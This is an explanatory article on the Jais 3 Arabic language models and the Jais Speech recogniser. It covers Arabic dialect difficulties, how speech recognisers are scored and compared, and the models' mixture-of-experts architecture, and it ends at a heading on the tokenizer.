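# Jais 3: the Arabic language and speech models from MBZUAI and Inception42

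## What was released in October 2026, and the background needed to follow it

Jais 3 is a set of six language models built for Arabic, released with a speech recognition model called Jais Speech. A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, and with suitable training it can answer questions, translate, write documents and send commands to other software. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the company Inception42, both in Abu Dhabi, announced the models on 15 October 2026, according to WAM (2026), the state news agency of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Jais 3 is the third generation of a family that dates to 2023. The developers, who sign as the Jais Team, described the work in a technical report in November, *Jais 3* (2026).

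The six language models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Jais Speech turns spoken Arabic into written text. According to Gulf News, it handles formal Arabic and the dialects of 19 Arab countries, identifies the dialect, and writes English or French words in Latin letters when a speaker mixes them in. Developers can combine Jais Speech with a language model so that the model acts on spoken instructions in Arabic or English.

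Much of the design effort went into making Jais 3 work as an agent, a model that carries out a task over several steps by using software tools. Haonan Li, a senior research scientist at the institute, described the intended use in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's new Arabic AI can understand dialects* (2026). After a meeting in Emirati Arabic, a government employee tells Jais 3 to transcribe the conversation, pick out the decisions, assign follow-up work to the right teams and prepare a presentation. Li added that the steps Jais 3 actually completes would depend on which tools an organisation connects and how much human review it requires.

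### What a user gets

The developers call Jais 3 a fleet of models. That describes the release better than "AI tool" or "platform", both of which The National used in one article, because no single Jais 3 program contains all the parts.

Anyone can download the language models and Jais Speech from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models, and run them with vLLM or SGLang, free programs for running models on a server. The Jais Team lists jaischat.ai as the web version for people who only want to chat. It also published JaisVoice, software that converts speech to text and passes it to a language model. A downloaded model has no access to files, calendars or search engines unless whoever installs it sets up those connections.

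Jais 3 is an open-weight family, which means that others can download the models' parameters (most of which are called weights) and run the models on their own machines. Customers of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, send their requests to the company's servers and cannot download the model. An open-weight model suits a ministry or a hospital that does not want to send its documents to an outside company, although the documents are still only as safe as the organisation's own security makes them. The Apache 2.0 licence on the Jais 3 models also allows others to modify them and use them commercially.

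Eric Xing, the president of MBZUAI and founder of the institute, says open source should mean considerably more than open weights. In a statement quoted by tbreak, he argued that science works when others can see the data, follow the method and reproduce the result. Jais 3 meets most of that standard. For each model, the developers published five checkpoints (copies saved at successive points in training), along with the training code, settings and logs, the corrected Arabic tests and the code that scores them. An outside laboratory can therefore continue training from any of the five checkpoints, but it cannot repeat the whole process exactly because the developers published only a sample of the training data.

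### The organisations

MBZUAI is an artificial intelligence university in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 it launched the Institute of Foundation Models, with staff in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris (Aletihad, 2026). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular uses. The institute released a family of these models, K2 Horizon, in September 2026 and then made Jais 3 from it. The institute's engineers have also worked on models for Hindi and Kazakh.

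Inception42 was called Inception when the first Jais models came out. It belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi artificial intelligence and cloud computing group. Cabral (2023), in *Gitex*, described Inception as G42's research and development arm and reported that G42 was merging it with two other units into a company named Core42. The Inception name survived, and when Jais 2 appeared in December 2025, MBZUAI (2025) listed Inception, "a G42 company", as one of its three makers.

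Inception began rebranding as Inception42 in June 2026. In Campaign Middle East's *G42's Inception rebrands to Inception42*, its head of marketing, Alan Griffin, said the company had changed from a research institute into a business that installs AI agents in governments and large enterprises. The UAE wants agents working in half of its federal government sectors, services and operations within two years, so Inception42 has a direct commercial interest in Jais 3 being good at agent work. Inception42 is also one of the two organisations that tested the models, so it matters which organisation produced each result.

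The third participant, Cerebras Systems, is a Californian company that builds AI computers around exceptionally large chips. It was also the third partner in the release of Jais 2, according to Middle East AI News' *Inception, Cerebras and MBZUAI release Jais 2 Arabic LLM*. The developers of Jais 3 name Cerebras as a collaborator but give no details. The technical report's contributor list groups people by task (training, data, evaluation, project management) and omits their employers, so it is hard to tell which parts of the work came from Cerebras, MBZUAI or Inception42.

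### Why Arabic is difficult for AI

More than 400 million people use Arabic every day, but they do not all use the same Arabic. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal variety of writing, news and official speech across the Arab countries. Children learn it at school. At home they speak a dialect, a regional variety of everyday Arabic, and the main groups are Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories) and Maghrebi (North Africa west of Egypt). The everyday Arabic of Morocco has a name of its own, Darija. The distance between these varieties shows even in a very short sentence, here "What do you want?" said to a man:

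| Variety | In Arabic script | Pronunciation |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | ماذا تريد؟ | *mādhā turīd?* |
| Egyptian | عايز إيه؟ | *ʿāyiz ēh?* |
| Moroccan Darija | شنو بغيتي؟ | *shnu bghiti?* |

The three versions share no words, and the Egyptian one puts the question word last. Training data drawn mainly from newspapers would contain a lot of the variety of Arabic in the first row and very little of the other two.

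The Jais Team writes that Arabic text on the web is limited and noisy, and that much of it is classical, religious or news prose. Dialects appear mostly in speech and private messages, which are rarely collected, and they have no standard spelling. The shortage also varies by dialect. Li told The National that there was little open data for the Gulf dialects, and that the Moroccan data was mostly Darija, leaving little for the region's other dialects. Developers can generate dialect text with an existing model, but Li's team found that open models tend to revert to Modern Standard Arabic, so the output needs a lot of filtering.

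Khaleej Times described research published in 2026 that compared 19 open models on five Arabic dialects (Emirati, Saudi, Egyptian, Syrian and Moroccan) and found that results varied substantially by dialect. Models also score lower in Arabic as a whole than in English. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam-style test, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured a gap of 14.7 percentage points for Meta's Llama 3.3, 7.8 for Google's Gemma 3 and 6.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3. Newer versions have since replaced all three, so these figures describe models that preceded Jais 3, not its current competitors.

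Many people also type dialect in Latin letters, a habit that began with phones and keyboards that lacked Arabic script. This way of writing is called Arabizi. It uses digits for sounds the Latin alphabet lacks, such as 3 for the throat consonant *ʿayn*, because it looks like the Arabic letter ع reversed, and 7 for a strong *h*. Arabizi has no fixed spelling either, so the Egyptian sentence in the table could be written "3ayez eh?", "3ayz eih?" or some other way. A language model treats the Arabic and Latin forms of a word as unrelated strings of characters until training connects them.

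Code-switching means moving between languages within a conversation or a sentence. Li's example is a speaker who starts in Emirati Arabic, uses English for a technical term and goes back to Arabic. To handle this, a text model mainly needs enough mixed text in its training data. Code-switching is harder for a speech recogniser, which must detect the change from the sound alone, while the speaker's accent stays the same, and then select which alphabet to write in.

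Ordinary Arabic print also leaves out short vowels. The letters mainly represent consonants and long vowels, while short vowels are shown by small signs above or below the letters, called vowel marks or *tashkeel*. Without these marks, the three letters كتب can be read as *kataba* ("he wrote"), *kutiba* ("it was written") or *kutub* ("books"). With them, the first is written كَتَبَ and the last كُتُب, which removes the ambiguity. Practised readers work out the right reading from context without noticing. Software has to work it out too when it reads a text aloud or adds the marks to a transcript, as Jais Speech can.

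Some of the missing vowels carry grammar. In MSA the ending of a noun shows its role in the sentence, and *i'rab*, or grammatical analysis, is the exercise of stating each word's role and its case or mood. For example, the words in رأى الولد الرجل are "saw", "the boy" and "the man". Pronounced *raʾā al-waladu al-rajula*, the sentence means that the boy saw the man. The analysis identifies *raʾā* as the verb, *al-waladu* as its subject, in the nominative case as shown by the final *-u*, and *al-rajula* as its object, in the accusative as shown by the final *-a*. If the two endings are swapped, the sentence means that the man saw the boy, although the printed letters are the same. Everyday dialects have dropped these case endings, so Arabic speakers learn *i'rab* in the classroom, much as they learn MSA itself. *I'rab* is a demanding test for a language model because a correct answer requires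 both applying the rule and reading the unmarked text correctly.

### How a language model works, and how Jais 3 came about

A language model first cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and then computes a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is finished. Each token the model writes takes a separate step, so text that is cut into more tokens takes more computation to write. The Jais Team counted 1.86 tokens per Arabic word with the tokenizer (the component that cuts the text) that Jais 3 uses, and 4.17 with cl100k, an older one from OpenAI. A thousand-word Arabic letter is therefore about 1,900 tokens with the first and 4,200 with the second.

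The parameters determine those probabilities. In a common storage format, each parameter takes two bytes. The smallest Jais 3 model therefore needs about 1.8 gigabytes of memory, which can fit on a phone, while the largest needs about 750 gigabytes, which requires a server with several specialised processors. A larger model can store more facts and finer patterns of language, but it generally needs more computation to produce each word.

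Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model gets its general abilities. The training program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and, at each position, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave only one in a hundred. The program then adjusts all the parameters very slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The model learns the rules of Arabic grammar without being given them, to the extent that they help it predict the next token, which is why a scarcity of dialect text directly harms its ability in dialects.

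A model that has only been pretrained may well follow a question with another question instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which questions are answered properly.

The Jais Team started from the six finished K2 Horizon models, which had already been through both steps and had some ability in Arabic, and put each one through four more stages. The first, continual pretraining, is further training on large amounts of new text, ending with a short "cooldown" on selected data. The second is supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and records of completed tasks. The third, final token preference optimization, is a brief stage that stops the model from falling into repetition loops. The fourth, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards,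 trains the model on its own answers after they have been scored using rules, reference answers or test programs.

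## Jais Speech: turning spoken Arabic dialects into text

Jais Speech is the only one of the seven models in the release that takes sound as its input. The other six are language models that work on text, so a speech recogniser has to transcribe a spoken request before they can act on it. Any wrong word in the transcript reaches the language model as if the user had said it. In *Sada-ASR*, Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) point out that a caller to a voice service cannot see the transcript and so cannot correct it. They work for EchoNova AI, a Dubai company with an Arabic voice agent for customer service. They had no part in making Jais Speech, which they test in the paper.

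### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements. Arabic recognisers commonly use 16,000 per second, so ten seconds of speech comes to 160,000 numbers. The recogniser first converts these into a more compact form. It cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, typically starting a hundredth of a second apart, and measures the energy of each slice in several dozen frequency bands. The bands are narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones, roughly as in human hearing. In this form, a long *ā* and a long *ī* have clearly different patterns, and an *s* appears as a patch of noise in the highest bands.

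A neural network called the encoder then turns the slices into a shorter sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Each vector describes a stretch of sound, taking into account the sounds before and after it, because neighbouring sounds change each other. The Arabic consonant ص, for instance, is a heavier kind of *s* that darkens the vowels beside it, and the vowel is often the best evidence of which *s* the speaker used. *High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Regime-Aware Megakernels and Kernel Fusion* (2026) gives a rate of 12.5 vectors per second for Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, a recent recogniser from the chip company NVIDIA. At that rate, an utterance of five to ten seconds becomes 63 to 125 vectors.

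The third component, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, as a language model does, but bases each choice on the encoder's vectors as well as the words already in the transcript. In many recent recognisers, the decoder is an ordinary language model, and a small adapter converts the encoder's vectors into the form in which that model normally receives text. The simplest way to run a decoder is to take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. For long recordings, EchoNova's recogniser, Sada-ASR, also cuts the audio into 30-second windows that overlap by two seconds, then joins the resulting texts.

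Developers train such a system on recordings paired with transcripts. The penalty for each token of the correct transcript is −log *p*, as in language-model pretraining. Transcripts are hard to get. EchoNova employs more than 100 annotators from across the Arab world and adds thousands of hours of web audio with less reliable labels. Audar, another developer of Arabic recognisers, reports using more than 300,000 hours of dialect speech in the first training stage of its small model. *GigaSpeech 3* (2026) also relies on weakly labelled speech for Algerian, Egyptian, Iraqi, Saudi and Syrian Arabic, because too few dialect recordings have matching transcripts.

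Because the decoder has learned patterns in written language, it can often use context to fill in a word when a passing car drowns out half of it. But those patterns can also lead it to write something the speaker didn't say. If most of the Arabic in its training data was MSA, it will tend to write the MSA form of a word even when the speaker clearly used the dialect form.

### What the developers have disclosed

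The launch announcement, carried by Gulf News, says that every model in the release, including Jais Speech, is built on K2 Horizon. However, the Jais Team's technical report, *Jais 3*, describes K2 Horizon as a set of six language models, which cannot process sound on their own. The most likely explanation is that the developers used one of the six as the decoder and attached an audio encoder to it. The announcement does not confirm this or say which model they used.

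Some indirect evidence suggests that Jais Speech writes its transcripts token by token, as a language model does. Its recommended settings, which are meant for models of that kind, are greedy decoding and a repetition penalty of 1.05, which makes tokens already in the transcript slightly less probable. Khaled and colleagues also found that a few of its transcripts repeated the same phrase over and over, a common fault of language models. When they cut every phrase that occurred more than ten times in a row down to ten copies, the error rate of Jais Speech fell from 16.53% to 16.41%.

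The announcement does not give Jais Speech's parameter count, number of training hours, training recordings or licence. The technical report has no section on speech and does not include the recogniser in its list of released material. The licence terms may differ from those of the language models, so an organisation that wants to build Jais Speech into a product would need to check the download page. For comparison, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, lists its Arabic recogniser at 2 billion parameters, and Falcon-ASR, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi launched eight days before Jais 3, has 1.6 billion, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages*.

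Jais Speech is almost certainly the model listed on Hugging Face as Jais-ASR, which comes from the Institute of Foundation Models and is described as "Arabic speech recognition for every dialect". The maker and description fit, and so does the date, since EchoNova tested the download on 15 and 16 October 2026, the day of the launch and the day after. The developers' own test results are on the model card, the page that accompanies the download, and the EchoNova paper reproduces their word error rates.

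### How to count the errors in a transcript

Word error rate (WER) compares the recogniser's output with a reference, a transcript that the testers treat as correct. Suppose that the reference is "the meeting will start at nine in the main hall", which has ten words, and that the recogniser writes "the meeting will start at five in main hall today". It has substituted "five" for "nine", deleted one "the" and inserted "today". With *S* substitutions, *D* deletions and *I* insertions in a reference of *N* words,

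WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N* = (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30%.

All three errors count equally, although only the wrong hour would make someone miss the start of the meeting. The rate can exceed 100% if a recogniser adds enough words that nobody said.

Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to letters. The Lebanese word for "a lot" is *ktīr*, written كتير, and the MSA form is كثير. A recogniser that writes the MSA form instead of the Lebanese one has one word wrong out of one, but only one letter out of four. CER therefore penalises dialect spelling variants less than word error rate does, which is useful because an acceptable spelling can count as a mistake when there is only one reference. It can also penalise a change in meaning too little. In Lebanese, بيصير ("he becomes") and بصير ("I become") differ by only one letter.

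Testers reduce the spelling problem by normalising both texts, which means removing certain spelling differences before comparing them. The most important case in Arabic is the *hamza*, a small sign written on some letters. People often omit it, for example by typing the name Ahmad as احمد instead of أحمد. If a ten-word sentence has two such words and the recogniser omits the sign in both, the word error rate is 20% without normalisation and zero with it. Khaled and colleagues remove these differences. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026), the report on a research competition in Arabic speech processing, kept them in its official rankings. A score from one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to how a system would rank in the other.

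Digits and alphabets can cause larger distortions. If the reference has the word for "nine" and the recogniser writes "9", a reader would see no error, but the scoring program counts one. The same happens when the reference spells an English word in Arabic letters and the recogniser uses Latin ones. Over EchoNova's whole test, Sada-ASR had a word error rate 1.83 points lower than Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2, which writes numbers as digits and English words in Latin letters and has no option to turn this off. On the clips without numbers or Latin letters, the lead shrank to 0.74 points.

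Jais Speech also writes English words in Latin letters, by design, so it may have lost points in the same way. The EchoNova paper makes the corrected comparison only for Microsoft's system.

### How accurately Jais Speech transcribes

The launch announcement said that Jais Speech had the lowest average word and character error rates of any model compared, including commercial services, but it did not name the other models or give figures. The model card does both, for six public test sets. The table shows the word error rates of Jais Speech and the two commercial services in the comparison. The developers measured all the figures themselves.

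| Test set | Type of speech | Jais Speech | Speechmatics Melia 1 | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADA | Saudi television | 30.85% | 34.74% | 33.96% |
| Common Voice 18.0 | Recordings by volunteers | 8.56% | 5.19% | 8.71% |
| MASC, clean part | Web audio | 16.12% | 16.23% | 16.91% |
| MASC, noisy part | Web audio | 25.44% | 25.89% | 27.15% |
| Casablanca | Eight dialects | 46.56% | 46.41% | 50.20% |
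| MGB-2 | Broadcasts, largely MSA | 9.59% | 12.61% | 10.30% |
| Average | | 22.85% | 23.51% | 24.54% |

The claim holds for the word error rates in this comparison, which also included five open-weight models with averages between 25.87% and 34.47%. But the margin over Speechmatics is small and comes almost entirely from Saudi television and news broadcasts. Speechmatics was clearly better on Common Voice. Both systems got nearly half the words wrong on Casablanca. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) lists Emirati and Yemeni among that dataset's eight varieties.

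The choice of systems to compare with Jais Speech matters more than the margin between them. The developers left out the current services of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as Falcon-ASR, which *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) presented on 7 October with an average of 20.92% on the same six sets. That figure may not be directly comparable with the Jais Speech result, because the public leaderboard that maintains the tests changed its scoring program in July 2026, partly to correct how it removed punctuation, and neither team stated which version it had used.

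EchoNova's private test avoids that problem because the company ran all twelve systems itself and scored them the same way. The test has 120 hours of speech in MSA and eight dialects. The company had not released it at the time, so no rival could have trained on it. Jais Speech came fifth by word error rate, at 16.41%. Sada-ASR (11.69%), Microsoft (13.51%), ElevenLabs (16.12%) and Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe (16.13%) ranked ahead of it, and the services of OpenAI and Speechmatics ranked behind it. Jais Speech came third by character error rate, at 6.89%, which suggests that its mistakes more often involve only a letter or two than those of ElevenLabs and Google do.

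| Variety | Jais Speech, WER | Jais Speech, CER | Microsoft, WER | Sada-ASR, WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 7.83% | 3.21% | 6.99% | 5.61% |
| Egyptian | 16.55% | 6.67% | 13.26% | 9.48% |
| Kuwaiti | 19.84% | 7.20% | 14.83% | 14.29% |
| Qatari | 20.32% | 9.65% | 17.02% | 15.82% |
| Saudi | 21.06% | 8.57% | 16.93% | 14.74% |
| Omani | 22.65% | 11.15% | 20.37% | 16.07% |
| Emirati | 23.86% | 10.83% | 20.22% | 18.57% |
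| Syrian | 26.54% | 10.64% | 19.98% | 20.16% |
| Lebanese | 30.35% | 13.82% | 23.05% | 24.96% |

EchoNova has an obvious interest in its own product, Sada-ASR, coming first, and Sada-ASR may have benefited from sharing spelling habits with the company's reference transcripts. The paper reports where Sada-ASR loses, and the company released 20 hours of the test with the scoring code so that others can check. Comparing Jais Speech with the other ten systems is more informative, because EchoNova had less reason to favour them. Jais Speech was by a wide margin the best of the six open-weight models. Audar's came next at 20.86%, and the others were between 26% and 29%. Cohere's came last, although Cohere's documentation calls it the most accurate open-source model for Arabic. An organisation that must keep its recordings on its own machines would therefore lose little accuracy by using Jais Speech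 instead of the ElevenLabs or Google service, though Microsoft's is still more accurate.

Jais Speech has an average word error rate of 22.65% over the eight dialects, nearly three times its rate for MSA. The ratio is similar for Sada-ASR (2.99) and Microsoft (2.61). At the Emirati rate of 23.86%, a transcript of a thousand words from a meeting would contain about 240 errors by this count. Many would be harmless spelling differences, but someone would still have to check names, figures and negations before the minutes went out.

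Khaled and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of Jais Speech's errors, but they did examine those of their own model, Sada-ASR, in Lebanese, and the pattern they found is probably common. Sada-ASR turned كتير into the MSA كثير 265 times, while Microsoft's model never did. Sada-ASR also replaced the Lebanese words for "this" and "we" with the MSA ones over a hundred times each, and tended to leave out false starts and repeated words. *SHAMS* (2026), a pronunciation benchmark for Levantine Arabic, shows the same shift towards MSA in examples where a model adapted to the dialect kept the spoken forms. Such changes may be harmless or even welcome in a meeting summary, but a court record or a study of the dialect should preserve the speaker's exact words.

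The eight dialects tested also leave out much of the advertised range of 19 countries. EchoNova's recordings contain no Maghrebi, Iraqi, Sudanese or Yemeni speech, and the announcement does not list the 19 countries or give a result for each. Even a complete list would hide differences within countries. *GigaSpeech 3* warns that a country label covers substantial regional and social variation. In MBZUAI's *How dialectal pretraining improves Arabic automatic speech recognition*, a co-author of a study at the university says that the dialect changes from one emirate to another within the UAE.

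That study, *Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition* (Djanibekov, Toyin and colleagues, 2024), examined how to cover so many varieties with limited data. The researchers collected speech in MSA, classical Arabic and the dialects of North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf, and continued training from an existing Arabic speech model. They studied three questions: which dialects to include in the early training, whether to fine-tune one model for each dialect or a single model for many, and how well the results carry over to dialects absent from the training. Earlier work had shown that training on MSA gives good results on MSA. The main finding, according to the title of the university's article, is that early training on dialects helps. The second and third questions matter a great deal for a single recogniser covering 19 countries, such as Jais Speech, because nobody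 has large amounts of accurately transcribed speech for all of those dialects.

Dialects are harder to transcribe when the sound is poor. For the NADI competition in July 2026, Sullivan and colleagues reduced dialect recordings to 4,000 measurements per second and then converted them back to the usual 16,000, to imitate a very bad connection. This removes all sound above 2,000 hertz, which carries much of the difference between consonants such as *s* and *f*. The best of nine teams had a word error rate of 43.24%, and the next two had just over 50%. Jais Speech did not yet exist, so these results only indicate how difficult the conditions are. They are a reason to test Jais Speech on real telephone calls before using it to transcribe them.

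### English and French words

When a speaker switches from Arabic to English, Jais Speech may write "meeting" in Arabic letters, as ميتنغ, which a search for the English word would miss. It may also replace an English word with a similar-sounding Arabic one, or mistake an unfamiliar dialect word for English. Some words don't clearly belong to one language. Arabic speakers commonly attach the Arabic article to an English noun, as in *il-meeting*, and كمبيوتر ("computer") has been an ordinary Arabic word for decades.

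How well a recogniser handles switches between languages depends largely on its training data. English makes up about a third of EchoNova's training hours, and the company's training transcripts keep switched words in Latin letters. Djanibekov and colleagues included switching into English and French in the published version of their study because, they said, it is common in parts of the Arab world and models trained only on Arabic can't handle it. Adding languages gives the recogniser more possible words to choose from at every step, so a developer also has to check that accuracy on plain Arabic does not drop.

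The NADI competition tested systems on 2,123 clips of Tunisian talks and podcasts in which speakers switched freely between Arabic, French and English. Three different systems finished within 0.12 points of one another in word error rate. The first was a 2-billion-parameter Arabic recogniser that its team had retrained in full. The second team trained only a small set of added parameters, 3.6% as many as its nearest rival trained. The third system combined the transcripts of ten recognisers by a vote on each word. A developer with a modest budget can evidently compete on this task by starting from a good existing model, as the makers of Jais Speech did.

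The announcement gives no separate result for switching between Arabic and English. An ordinary word error rate would not measure this well, since a few English words in a long Arabic recording hardly change the total, even if the recogniser gets them all wrong.

### Identifying the dialect

A dialect identifier takes a recording and chooses a label from a fixed list, such as the names of countries. It can use pronunciation, vocabulary, rhythm and intonation. For example, the letter ق is pronounced as a *g* in much of the Gulf and as a glottal stop in Cairo. Some speech recognisers use a separate program to identify the dialect, and others write the label as part of the transcript. The announcement does not say which method Jais Speech uses, what labels it can give or how often they are right.

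Dialect identification can be unreliable on recordings from new sources. The organisers of NADI 2026 built a simple identifier that was 81.19% accurate on recordings similar to its training data, but 28.70% accurate on recordings from other sources. The best competing team identified the correct country for 56.15% of those clips. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the problem to identifiers that fit their training data too closely. If most of the Kuwaiti speech in a collection comes from the same few television programmes, a model can score well by recognising the studio sound or the presenters, without learning much about Kuwaiti Arabic.

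The organisers made the test harder and more realistic by not revealing which countries the recordings came from. Entrants knew only that the countries were among the 20 in an existing collection. The test covered 18 city dialects from six countries. Five of the six best entries started from models built specifically for Arabic, which is mildly encouraging for Jais Speech.

A wrong dialect label matters little if it is only a note at the top of a transcript. But some systems use the label to choose the next step, such as sending the recording to a recogniser for that dialect. Waheed, Talafha and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Dialect-Aware Arabic Speech Recognition System*, combined dialect identification and speech recognition in a demonstration called VoxArabica. If a system used the label to choose the recogniser, a Syrian speaker misidentified as Egyptian would get a poor transcript.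 A voice agent that used the label to choose the dialect of its reply would make a more noticeable mistake.

### Adding vowel marks

A speech recogniser has an advantage over a program that adds vowel marks to written text, because the recording contains the vowels that print leaves out. Jais Speech can in principle transcribe those vowels from the audio, and use grammar and context only where the sound is unclear.

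Speakers of Modern Standard Arabic often drop the case endings, even in fairly formal speech, and say *al-walad* where the full form is *al-waladu*. A transcript with complete vowel marks would add a vowel the speaker left out, while one that followed the recording would look incomplete to a grammar teacher. A wrong guess at an ending can also swap the subject and object. Vowel marks make an earlier transcription mistake more convincing too, because a fully marked word looks carefully edited even when it is wrong.

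Most research on adding vowel marks concerns MSA or classical Arabic, so there is less material for checking the marks in dialect. *SHAMS* found no earlier benchmark for the task in Levantine. The NADI competition included a task on restoring vowel marks from speech in 2025 but not in 2026. The developers' announcement gives no accuracy figure for the marks that Jais Speech adds. EchoNova's results don't measure this accuracy either, because its scoring program deletes all vowel marks before comparing the texts.

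## The six language models and the K2 Horizon models they start from

Each of the six Jais 3 language models began as the finished K2 Horizon model of the same size. The Jais Team trained it further, mostly on Arabic, which changed the values of its parameters but not their arrangement (the architecture) or the tokenizer. A Jais 3 model's speed, memory use and maximum document length therefore come almost entirely from K2 Horizon.

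The Jais Team started from K2 Horizon models that could already follow instructions and use tools, because it wanted to keep those abilities. Most developers who adapt a model to a new language instead start from one that has only been pretrained and teach it to follow instructions afterwards. Further training can erode a model's existing abilities, so the team mixed some of K2 Horizon's earlier training data into every large training stage.

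### How K2 Horizon was trained

The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) released K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026 and described it in a technical report, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026). The four middle sizes were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens, the largest model on 15 trillion and the smallest on 5 trillion. Language models generated about 10 trillion of the tokens in the pretraining collection. The main stage of Arabic training for Jais 3 used about 0.2 trillion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to pretrain the middle sizes.

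The K2 Team had to decide how much of the pretraining text should be ordinary web pages. In trials with models of 1.5 billion parameters, a mix rich in instruction-style examples averaged 40.5 points over 13 tests, and a mix rich in web text averaged 36.6. The team then trained 33 small models on each candidate mix, fitted formulas to the results and extrapolated to the full size of 31 billion parameters. This reversed the ranking, with a predicted score of 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the other. The team chose the web-heavy mix, although the prediction extrapolated about 20 times beyond the largest model in the fit. Checking it would have required a second full-size training run.

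The "mid-training" that followed pretraining used about 1.9 trillion tokens for most sizes, including longer documents, worked reasoning and records of agents using tools. The team then trained five copies of the largest model by reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of work, such as search or tool use. It merged their parameters into one model and fine-tuned the result.

K2 Horizon's pretraining already included a fair amount of Arabic. Text in languages other than English made up about 7% of the mix, and Arabic was the second largest of these languages after French. The K2 Team had 512 billion Arabic tokens available, some of them from data collected for earlier Jais models. If the team sampled each language in proportion to the available text, Arabic made up about 2% of pretraining, or roughly 420 billion tokens for the middle sizes. That estimate is well above the 150 billion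 or so tokens in the Arabic portion of Jais 3's main training stage. The gains from adaptation (9 to 35 points on the developers' Arabic average) may therefore be due more to the concentration of the new Arabic text and its much larger share of dialect than to its quantity.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

The 7B model represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 36 layers. Each layer mainly consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token's vector separately. Four of the six models are dense, meaning that every token uses all the parameters in every layer. Three of those (3.7B, 7B and 32B) copy their depth, width and number of attention heads from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but not their parameters.

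| Model | Design | Parameters used per token | Parameters stored | Pretraining tokens | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | Dense | 0.9 billion | 1.1 billion | 5.0 trillion | 128K |
| 3.7B | Dense | 3.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 21.9 trillion | 512K |
| 7B | Dense | 6.9 billion | 9.0 billion | 21.9 trillion | 512K |
| 32B | Dense | 32.2 billion | 34.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 512K |
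| 36B | Mixture of experts, with expert values in attention | 4.7 billion | 37.4 billion | 21.9 trillion | 512K |
| 375B | Mixture of experts | 23.6 billion | 379.2 billion | 15.1 trillion | 512K |

The models have more parameters than their names indicate because the counts in the names exclude two large matrices. One holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the other converts the final vector into token probabilities. In the 7B model, each matrix has 250,624 × 4,096 entries, so together they add 2.05 billion parameters. The third column of the table also excludes them. vLLM's *K2 Horizon 375B* includes them, so it gives 26.67 billion active parameters for the largest model instead of 23.6 billion.

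The 375B model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks. The first three of its 61 layers are ordinary dense ones. Each of the other 58 has 192 "routed" experts and one shared expert that every token uses. A small component called the router computes a score for each routed expert from the token's vector *x*, and the eight with the highest scores process the token. The layer adds up their outputs *E*ᵢ(*x*), each multiplied by a weight *p*ᵢ(*x*) derived from its score:

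output = Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*) · *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the eight chosen experts,

and then adds the output of the shared expert. Nobody assigns subjects or languages to the experts. The division of work emerges in training, and there need not be an "Arabic expert" among them.

Each expert consists of three tables of 6,144 × 1,792 numbers, or 33 million parameters. The routed experts in all 58 layers have 368 billion parameters, 97% of the model. Each token passes through only nine experts per layer, or 17 billion parameters, and attention and the dense layers bring the total per token to 23.6 billion. The server must keep all the experts in memory because the next token may use different ones.

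For a single user, how fast a model generates text depends largely on how much data the processors must read from memory for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, they read about 50 gigabytes of weights per token for the 375B model and 67 gigabytes for the dense 32B model, even though the 375B model takes up eleven times as much memory. The 375B model's advantage shrinks when a server handles many requests together, because the requests collectively use more of its experts.

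### Attention in the 36B model

In attention, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. In "the minister met the ambassador and thanked him", a high weight on "ambassador" when the model processes "him" would add information about the ambassador to the vector for "him".

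Normally the model gets the value by multiplying the token's vector by one table of parameters, *v* = *xW*. The 36B model has 64 such tables in each layer, and a router selects four of them for each token:

*v* = Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*) · SiLU(*xW*ᵢ), summed over the four chosen tables.

SiLU is a simple curved function applied to each number. The K2 Team calls the design Mixture-of-Value Attention, or MoVA. The model stores only the combined value, so the 64 tables do not increase the memory needed for a long conversation. The feed-forward part of most layers is also a mixture of experts, with 8 of 100 routed experts active.

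At the end of pretraining, the 36B model was 1.2 to 3.7 points behind the dense 32B on four English-language tests, but it used about a seventh as many parameters per token. Both trained on identical data, which makes this an unusually well-controlled comparison of a sparse model with a dense one. But it doesn't show how much of the result is due to MoVA, because the 36B also has the feed-forward experts and a new kind of gate, which scales the output of attention up or down.

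### The tokenizer and the cost of Arabic

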